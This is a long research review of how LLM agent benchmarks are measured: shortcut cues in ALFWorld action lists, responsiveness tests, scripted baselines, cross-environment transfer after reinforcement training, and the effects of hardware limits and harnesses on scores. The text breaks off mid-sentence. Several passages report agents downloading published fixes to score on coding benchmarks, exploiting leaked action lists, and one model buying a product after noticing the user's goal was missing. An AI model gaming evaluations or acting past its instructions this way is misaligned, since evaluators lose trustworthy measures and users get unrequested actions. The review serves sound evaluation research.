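In an example prompt from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, an agent standing at a dining table has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The observation names seven objects on the table, and the list of commands has one "take" command for each. None of them is for a mug, so the agent can tell from the list alone that the table has no mug. Chen and Chen wrote a second version of Patrol that reads only the list of commands, and it also solved all 134 unseen games.

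Researchers knew about this kind of leak before LLM agents existed. Shridhar and colleagues first gave their agent a list of candidate commands, but the agent quickly overfitted and failed completely in the visual version of the household. They made it write its commands word by word instead, but later training setups include the list again.

### Testing trained agents under changed conditions

Chen and Chen's evaluation protocol, LOOKOUT, changes the observation, the list of actions or the results of actions, and measures how an agent's behavior changes. They applied it to two open models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and to four agents trained from them by reinforcement learning. The strongest was a 7B agent trained with GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' method. GiGPO rewards an agent for complete runs that do better than other runs of the same game, and for single actions that lead to better results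 than other actions taken from the same state.

The table gives success rates on the unseen games for the 7B model before and after this training.

| Condition | What changes | Before training | After GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 18.7% | 91.8% |
| Emptied observations | The prompt contains no observations, but the list is accurate | 9.7% | 74.6% |
| Decoy actions | At every stop, the list offers to take the target, whether or not it is there | 19.4% | 83.6% |
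| Both | Emptied observations and decoy actions | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Silent failures | 30% of attempts to take, clean or otherwise handle an object have no effect | 10.4% | 87.3% |
| True hint | The task names a place that holds the target | 36.6% | 99.3% |
| False hint | The task names a place that does not hold it | 3.0% | 64.9% |

Either input is evidently enough for most of the trained agent's gain. When both models were tested with empty observations, the trained agent retained 89% of its gain over the untrained model. It retained 88% when the list contained decoys, but only 21% with both changes together. A success rate of 91.8% therefore doesn't show that an agent can work from descriptions of its surroundings, since it could have solved most of the same games without them.

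The list is accurate, and an agent that will always have one can reasonably use it. But many real environments don't provide a list of every action currently possible.

Chen and Chen also removed the list altogether, and every agent scored zero. They don't treat this as a test of perception, because the list also supplies the exact names that the game accepts. Without it, the GiGPO agent tried to go to "coffee table 1" when the game required "coffeetable 1".

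### Measuring responsiveness

A success rate over complete games shows that an input matters, but not how the agent reacts to it at a particular moment. For that, Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited each one so that the correct next action changed. The edits were of four kinds:

- adding the target where it was absent,
- removing it where it was present,
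- replacing the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens",
- showing a closed container as open and empty.

They applied each edit to the observation alone, to the list alone, or consistently to both. The responsiveness to an edit $e$ is the resulting change in how likely the agent is to choose the affected action:

$$R_e = \sigma_e\,[\,\pi(A_e \mid x^e) - \pi(A_e \mid x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^e$ is the edited input, and $A_e$ is the action whose correctness the edit changes. $\pi$ is the probability that the agent chooses that action, estimated from eight samples. The sign $\sigma_e$ is $+1$ if the edit should make the action more likely and $-1$ if it should make it less likely. Suppose an agent takes a visible bowl in seven of eight samples, but in only one of eight after an edit removes the bowl from its input. Its responsiveness is $-1 \times (1/8 - 7/8)$,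 or 0.75. The score is 1 for an agent that follows every edit and 0 for one that ignores them.

| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | Success replaced by "Nothing happens" (both edited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The 7B agent relies more on the observation and the 1.5B agent more on the list, although both were trained with the same method. The success rates do not show this difference. Training also more than doubled the 7B model's responsiveness to consistent edits, so the model did not simply learn a routine that ignores its input. Part of that increase may only reflect better play, because a model that rarely chooses the right action will also rarely respond correctly to an edit.

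Training barely improved the agent's attention to failed actions. When an action had no effect and the game returned "Nothing happens", the 7B agent immediately repeated the action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won 87.3% of these games because it discovered the problem later, when the game did not permit the next command it needed. This delay added 7.4 steps per game.

When given the false hint, the 7B agent went to the named place first in every unseen game, which is a sensible response to a hint. The detour should have used only a few of its 50 steps, yet its success rate fell by 26.9 points. The agent apparently has trouble resuming its usual search after a wrong start.

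### Did the agents fail because the tests were unfamiliar?

The agents never encountered decoy commands or silent failures in training, so they may fail these tests because they had no chance to learn how to handle them, not because they can't use the information. Chen and Chen acknowledge this and propose fine-tuning a control agent on games with such changes, then testing it in the same way. If the control agent learns to ignore decoys and retry failed actions, the original agent mainly lacked exposure. If it still fails after plenty of practice, a lack of perception is the more likely explanation.

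The objection applies less to some results than to others. Emptied observations were also unfamiliar, but the 7B agent still solved 74.6% of the games, so there is no failure for unfamiliarity to explain. The agent must have got the information from the list. The reply "Nothing happens" wasn't new, since ALFWorld normally gives it after a failed command, although the agents may rarely have seen it after a permitted one. The low score with both changes is the most ambiguous, because that condition both removes information and adds misleading commands.

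Each agent also played each game only once, always choosing its most likely output. The 8.2-point drop with decoys is 11 games out of 134, with a margin of error almost as large as the drop. The drop on the seen games was also 11 games, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The drop with both changes is far too large to be due to chance.

All six models are small members of one family, released in 2024. Larger models, agents trained on demonstrations, and agents trained without an action list may use their inputs differently.

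### Other agents that ignore their input

Text-game agents that predate LLM agents could score well without understanding the text. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained a small neural network on 12 text adventures. They trained a second agent with every observation and command replaced by a fixed random code, so that "open trap door" no longer resembled "open door". The agent with scrambled text finished with 25% of the available points on average, compared with 21% for the agent with real text, and did worse on only one game. Each agent was trained and tested on the same game and chose from a list of valid commands, so it could memorize which code to choose in each situation. Yao and colleagues also pointed out that such a list reveals information about the game, since "unlock box" can only be valid if there is a locked box.

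Current LLM agents can understand a task description, but they don't always use it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from partway through tasks in a science game, a web shop and ALFWorld, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The prompt told the agent it could ask a question, but GPT-5.6-Sol still chose an ordinary action in 36.7% of its responses in the science game, 94.6% in the shop and 81.3% in ALFWorld. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but 28.9% of the time when it still had a choice to make, such as where to take an object.

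Some of these actions are reasonable guesses. The researchers hid the task but kept the record of earlier actions, so an agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can infer what it was probably doing. Other actions are harder to defend. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, assumed its earlier choice of a gray curtain must have been correct, and bought the curtain.

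Liu and colleagues also kept the situation fixed but changed the task so that the originally recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models chose the old action more often as fine-tuning on demonstrations progressed. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. During this training, the models' attention shifted from the task description toward the current observation. This fits the increased responsiveness of the GiGPO agent, which Chen and Chen measured by editing the situation, not the task.

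Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's reasoning less dependent on its input, which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call template collapse. They detect it by calculating which of a batch of prompts was most likely to have produced a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning could have come from any of 64 prompts, the calculation identifies the right one only 1.6% of the time. They argue that collapse happens when runs on the same prompt all get similar rewards. The model learns from differences between those rewards, so it then learns little about the task, and parts of the training procedure that don't depend on the prompt have more influence. A benchmark that one routine can almost always solve might create these conditions.

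Agents can overlook even a complete solution to their task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put such solutions into the environments of three benchmarks, usually as a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
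| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

A model that reviewed the agents' reasoning found no case in which an agent left such a file alone because it suspected a trap. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest.

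Jain's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 often retrieved the published fix on SWE-bench Pro seems to conflict with this, but both the models and the behavior differ. Opus 4.8 got fixes from the project history or the web, while the agents in the solution experiment came across a file they had no reason to expect. An agent that is good at finding what it looks for may still miss useful information it didn't expect.

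### What can a scripted baseline prove?

Simple programs also do well on some newer benchmarks. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, the agent helps customers fix their phones. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, built a controller for these tasks that uses simple rules to extract a few facts from each message, then chooses the next step from a table computed in advance. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants in transit kiosks, includes a script that calls three tools in a fixed order.

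| Benchmark | Score of the program | Scores of language models |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen games | 100% | Qwen2.5-7B: 18.7% untrained, 91.8% after GiGPO |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 79% | Qwen3.8-27B: 29%; Claude Opus 5.5: 96% |
| MetroLLM-Bench | 77.1 | Mistral Nemo 12B: 56.7; Ministral 8B: 85.7 |

An agent can reach a program's score without any skill the program lacks. The program Patrol solves every unseen game in ALFWorld even though it can't recover from a failed action, so solving those games doesn't require that ability. Vatsa and Eiers found that success on the telecom tasks came from making every check on the list, in almost any order, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis.

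The simpler the program, the stronger this argument is. Patrol was built with a template for each type of task and statistics from the training games, which is still far less than the general ability people attribute to successful agents. A much more elaborate program might have the skill being tested, as a chess engine does, and then its success would not show that an agent can pass without that skill.

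A script's success also can't show how a particular agent gets its score. The GiGPO agent and Patrol both do well under normal conditions, but when the list contained decoys, the version of Patrol that reads only the list fell to 18.7%, while the agent solved 83.6%. With silent failures, the version that reads observations solved 33.6% and the agent 87.3%. The agent is clearly doing more than either script, but Chen and Chen could establish this only by changing the agent's inputs. However, a slightly longer script may be enough to pass a new test. Patrol's score with silent failures rose to 100% once it had a rule to repeat any action that had no effect.

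A benchmark that a script solves perfectly can still be hard for a language model. Feng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, completed 60.3% of ALFWorld tasks. A model has to work out the search routine that people programmed into Patrol by hand, which is a real but limited achievement. A low score from one script also doesn't show that a benchmark is hard to script, because someone may still find a better script.

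A script is most useful when its results are broken down by task type. The MetroLLM-Bench script scored 93.5 on finding routes and 91.7 on fares, but 52.1 on time-dependent questions. A model's high score on routes may therefore show only that it can pass along a tool's output. The time-dependent questions are a better test of whether it can make decisions.

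## Do gains from training carry over to new environments?

An agent trained in ALFWorld may have learned skills that work elsewhere, or only a routine for finding household objects, such as patrol, that is useless outside ALFWorld. Its ALFWorld score doesn't show which it learned, so several research groups have trained agents in one environment and tested them in others.

Most of these agents went through reinforcement fine-tuning. The model attempts each training task several times, a grader scores the runs, and the training procedure makes the actions in the better runs more likely. GRPO, the most common method, compares each run with the others on the same task:

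$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for run $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all runs on that task. A positive $A_i$ makes the run's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight runs succeed, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

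All of the reward comes from the training environment, so training strengthens whatever works there. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that this can include habits that suit one set of tools, one grader or one task template. New tasks from the same environment share these features, so testing on them can't reveal such habits.

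### From easy tasks to hard ones

Gains carry over well within one environment. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop (finding and buying a product), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game), ALFWorld, and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the 7B model did on them before training, and trained separate agents on each group. All scores are averages over eight runs per task.

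The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks raised these scores by 39.7 points on average, which is 88% of the gain from training on hard tasks. But "hard" here only means that the untrained model did badly, perhaps because it didn't know the environment's commands or rules, which training on easy tasks also teaches.

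Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. The evidence for this order is mixed, since it gave the best overall score in only five of ten comparisons.

### Testing in the other four environments

The researchers then tested each agent in the four environments it had not trained in. The table gives the change in the 7B model's score, in points.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
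|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in other environments, about 8% as much. The 3B model gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 in others.

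Fifteen of the 20 changes in other environments were positive. Some of the changes are too small to interpret because the test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks. A second training run might also have produced a somewhat different agent.

Training in SearchQA produced the largest positive transfer, raising the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Better search queries plausibly explain the gain. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar and got many irrelevant products. After training, it searched for the key details instead.

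Training in BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of available actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. This explanation is reasonable, since the agents in Chen and Chen's ALFWorld audit relied on a similar list. But it can't be complete, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

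### Training in more than one environment

Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs, to test whether the later training damaged skills learned in the first. If it did, developers could not build a general agent one environment at a time.

The agents forgot little during the second stage, when their scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6, when it was followed by SearchQA.

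Xi and colleagues conclude that agents trained in two environments in sequence match or exceed agents trained only in the second. They did so in five of the 20 pairs, and in most of the others they scored within a few points of the agents trained only in the second environment. However, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, 13 points lower than an agent trained only in BabyAI.

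Training in a second environment barely improved agents' performance in the remaining three environments. The average gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points across all 20 training pairs, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The order of training sometimes made a large difference. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than agents trained in the reverse order. The researchers suggest that BabyAI works better as a first stage because it gives more detailed feedback.

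Agents trained in all five environments reached similar final scores whether they trained in one environment after another or on a random mix of tasks, although long sequences caused more noticeable forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Mixed training is therefore a practical way to get one agent that does well in all five. The experiment can't show whether that agent would do well in a sixth, because it held no environment out for testing.

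### Which training environments do the least harm?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent will do in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments, WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (simulated science experiments) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and tested it in the other three. The original model could do almost nothing in WebShop or SciWorld, so in the main comparison they first trained it to imitate recorded runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (a supervised warm-up). They ran each experiment three times.

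All 12 scores outside the training environments fell. The table gives the changes in points, the amount of text describing each state, and the number of steps in a run before this training. The researchers identified the last two as important. Failed runs count as 50 steps, so the step count also reflects how often the agent fails.

| Trained in | Gain there | Average change elsewhere | Characters per state | Steps per run |
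|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which have long descriptions and long runs, did the least harm to performance in other environments. But with only four environments, many other properties would fit this ranking about as well. For example, agents trained on SciWorld improved the least in their own environment and those trained on ALFWorld improved the most, so agents that learned more in training may have lost more elsewhere.

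To check this, Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban training, which raised the gain on Sokoban to 68.4 points. The average loss in other environments grew to 4.7 points but was still smaller than the 6.7 points lost after training on ALFWorld, so the size of the gain does not fully explain the losses.

Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered SciWorld success from 18.0% to 13.0%, and training on ALFWorld lowered it to 10.0%. Liu and colleagues report that Sokoban training generalizes better to SciWorld, even though SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve moving and using objects in rooms. But after the longer Sokoban training, SciWorld success was 9.7%, so the advantage over ALFWorld had disappeared.

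Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence about how the amount of text affects transfer. In about half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the state descriptions, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. For agents trained in ALFWorld, WebShop or Sokoban, this reduced the average performance loss in other environments from 5.1 to 2.8 points. About two thirds of the improvement came from the agent trained in WebShop, whose ALFWorld success rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. The random details also make the states more varied, which may matter more than the added length.

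The supervised warm-up protected some skills but made others easier to lose. Liu and colleagues compared it with using only a short period of reinforcement fine-tuning in WebShop. Without the warm-up, training in Sokoban cut the model's WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%. With it, success fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the warm-up data did not include Sokoban, and training in WebShop then cut Sokoban success from 14.1% to 9.0%. Without the warm-up, Sokoban success stayed at about 12.5%.

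Step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect. An agent trained in ALFWorld solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting and 1.0% when it didn't. The researchers switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of this drop may come from testing without it. A developer who looked only at the training environment could easily be wrong to switch reasoning off. For the model with the warm-up, this raised the gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to 60.7 points but lowered ALFWorld success from 20.0% to 9.2%.

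### How the choice of held-out environments decides the answer

Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained small models in single environments, but the first group found small average gains in other environments and the second found losses. The starting models probably explain part of the difference. The Llama model had already practiced three of the four environments during its warm-up, so it had skills that further training could weaken. The Qwen models had no such preparation and could still learn the basics of using tools. Prior practice can't be the only reason, because the Llama model without the warm-up also got much worse in ALFWorld after WebShop training.

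The measured transfer also depends on which environments a study holds out. Averaging the columns of Xi and colleagues' table, without the training environments, gives these changes for the 7B model:

| Held-out environment | Average change |
|---|---|
| BabyAI | +10.6 |
| TextCraft | +4.2 |
| WebShop | +3.9 |
| SearchQA | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | −1.4 |

Holding out only BabyAI would have shown substantial transfer, while holding out only SearchQA and ALFWorld would have shown none. Excluding BabyAI from the held-out tests lowers the overall average gain from 3.4 to 1.7 points.

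Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy targets because they require little background knowledge. SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. Part of a transfer gain may therefore come from learning to produce valid commands. A simple model of this is

$$p = f \cdot s$$

where $f$ is the chance that the agent follows the required format throughout a run, and $s$ is its chance of solving the task if it does. Suppose $s$ is 40% before and after training, but $f$ rises from 50% to 90%. The score rises from 20% to 36% without any improvement in the agent's decisions. In an environment where the agent already followed the format perfectly, the same training would add nothing.

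Gains can also carry over strongly when environments call for similar actions and knowledge. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model trained in one of six social environments and tested in all of them. The two largest transfers were between Craigslist and Marketplace, which both involve negotiating prices. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. These results are useful if the agent will negotiate prices, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

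However, *CrossEnv* (2026), a study of agents that combine several tool environments, did not find consistently larger gains on test tasks that were more similar to the training data. The agents also improved on workflows of up to 28 tool calls after training on workflows of at most 14.

A low starting score also biases the result toward positive transfer. An agent that scores 0% on a new benchmark can't get worse, so the benchmark can detect only improvement. Liu and colleagues left SciWorld out of their comparison without warm-up because the model's success there was close to zero.

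The harness can even change the apparent direction of transfer. *CoTrace* (2026) tested a model on SWE-bench Lite before and after supervised training on command-line tasks. In a simple standard harness, success fell from 34.7% to 24.7% after training, which looks like harmful transfer. In a harness developed alongside the trained model, that model solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. Much of the apparent loss came from runs that did not finish in the way the standard harness required.

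Results from one model may not hold for another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the same mathematics training moved Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

### Do more environments help?

Training on many environments usually helps with new ones of the same general kind. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to add training data for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Developers can add new worlds (code repositories, apps or websites), new tasks, or more runs on existing tasks. The researchers fitted curves of the form

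$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, $D$ is the amount of one kind of data, and $L_\infty$ is the part that more of it can't remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.44 for worlds, about 0.25 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated runs. Doubling the number of worlds would therefore remove about 26% of the reducible part of $L$, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for runs.

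In one experiment, He and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed but replaced 64 technical variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. Success on coding tasks from unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. The agent generalized to new repositories, but it was still fixing code in the same format, which is a much smaller change than moving from shopping to a grid world. For web tasks, the researchers held out only tasks, not whole sites.

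Other studies used many more environments. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in up to 1,978 automatically built environments. The model's average score on four tool-calling tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after the first 500 environments. Some of the gain may come from the supervised training on 40,000 recorded runs that preceded reinforcement fine-tuning, because the 18.4% score is for the original model, before that supervised training.

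Training on very few environments can be worse than not training at all. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 synthetic environments severely lowered performance, training on 100 raised it substantially, and training on 526 raised it further. *EnvFactory* (2026) also found that performance improved as the number of environments increased from 50 to 85, with diminishing returns.

Training on more environments does not always improve agents that work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on increasing numbers of environments from a pool of 200 visual ones. Performance did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. The researchers kept total computation fixed, so each additional environment left less practice for the others. Conflicts between environments also seem to matter. Compared with training a separate model on each environment,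 training one model on a mixture lowered the average score by 10.7% when the environments used images and by 1.3% when the same environments used text.

### Does the gap narrow with larger models?

Two studies from Surge AI, a company that produces training data, used much larger models and reported larger average gains outside the training environments. In the first, Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other professional software. In the second, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks.

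| Study | Model | Training | Average gain on held-in tests | Average gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 8B, after warm-up | One environment | +36.3 | −4.4 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | One environment | +41.5 | +3.4 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Two environments in sequence | +39.3 | +3.8 |
| Mehta and colleagues, professional software | Qwen3.5 122B | 363 tasks in 27 categories | +17.5 | +5.4 |
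| Mehta and colleagues, coding | Kimi K2.7 Code, 1T | 1,700 tasks | Not measured | +11.7 |

The gap is narrower in the study of professional software, where the model retained about 31% of its gain in new environments, compared with 8% for the Qwen2.5 7B model. Most of this difference arises because the model gained less in its training environments, not because it gained more in new ones. The 31% is also very uncertain because the held-in test had only 40 tasks, of which the model solved 4 before training and 11 after.

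The outside tests varied in how closely they resembled the training tasks. The largest gain, 9.6 points, was on Toolathlon, a benchmark that shares some tools with the training tasks. Two coding benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, since the training included no software engineering. Success rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. However, the model had also imitated 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model before reinforcement fine-tuning, so it is unclear from this study which stage produced the transfer.

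In the coding study, all six tests were also coding or command-line benchmarks, so its 11.7-point gain is not comparable to transfer from a shop to a household. The smallest gain, 4.7 points, was on SWE-Bench Pro, which had the same task format as the training tasks and a similar harness. The largest, 20 points, was on SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete software systems and used an unfamiliar harness, but it represents only four more solved tasks out of 20. Two other benchmarks started at 1.4% and 0%, so their scores could hardly fall.

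In the study of professional software, the agent's behavior on SWE-Bench Pro also changed. The share of runs in which it used a formal test to check its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. Checking work is useful in many environments, so this habit is more likely to transfer than knowledge of where to find bowls in ALFWorld. Neither study trained a small model on the same tasks for comparison, so it is unclear whether the larger gains elsewhere came from the size of the models, the training tasks or the choice of tests.

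## How far do scores move when the task stays the same but the conditions change?

Testing an agent in a new environment changes the goal, the commands and the necessary knowledge at once. Researchers can also keep the tasks fixed and change only the conditions the agent works under. Some conditions, such as the test computer's memory, differ between evaluations without anyone intending to test their effect. Researchers change others deliberately, for example by renaming tools or rewording requests.

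### Memory and processor limits

When agents write and run programs, the capacity of the computer they use can affect their scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measures this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

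Anthropic and the leaderboard's provider enforced the recommendations differently. The software that runs such tests has one setting for the amount of memory it guarantees and another for the limit at which it stops the run. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six levels of resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table gives three of them.

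| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but successes rose by only about 2, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, while successes rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished and failed. The extra memory made the benchmark easier by letting agents install large packages or run demanding tests.

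Limits can also favor some models over others. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under the strict limit they run out of memory before writing any solution code. Others implement the mathematics from scratch, which works at either setting.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched. It also suggests that benchmark developers specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to set its time, processor and memory limits. The method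 needs enough runs, since a small sample could hide a real difference between the two settings.

Conditions can also change after a benchmark's release, as outside software and websites are updated. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including faulty instructions, faulty graders and outdated environments. The paper's corrections raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking.

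### The harness around the model

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that AI companies release with new models. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but both models score more than 20 points higher in Meta's. The companies may have used different versions of the benchmark, tools, budgets or scoring rules as well as different harnesses.

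Comparisons meant to isolate the harness have also found large effects. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out two problems with most harness comparisons. They rely on single runs, whose scores can differ by several points even when nothing changes, and the harness may be poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Models may also look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early tests with web access, 71% of runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix, so a harness with good search tools could raise scores without helping the model write code.

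Liu and Han therefore blocked the network and compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, send much longer instructions, and shorten the conversation when it grows too long. The table gives the success rates of four models on 445 tasks, which exclude the hardest. Where there is a second number, it is the result of a rerun.

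| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of those tasks, as did rerunning the same harness.

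Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Many of the model's responses hit a length limit, and OpenCode does not continue a response that has been cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks but by only 1.8 on the other 445. The larger lead appeared in both runs, but a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

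*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These shares make the effects look smaller than they are. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, so 0.3% of it corresponds to a typical deviation of up to

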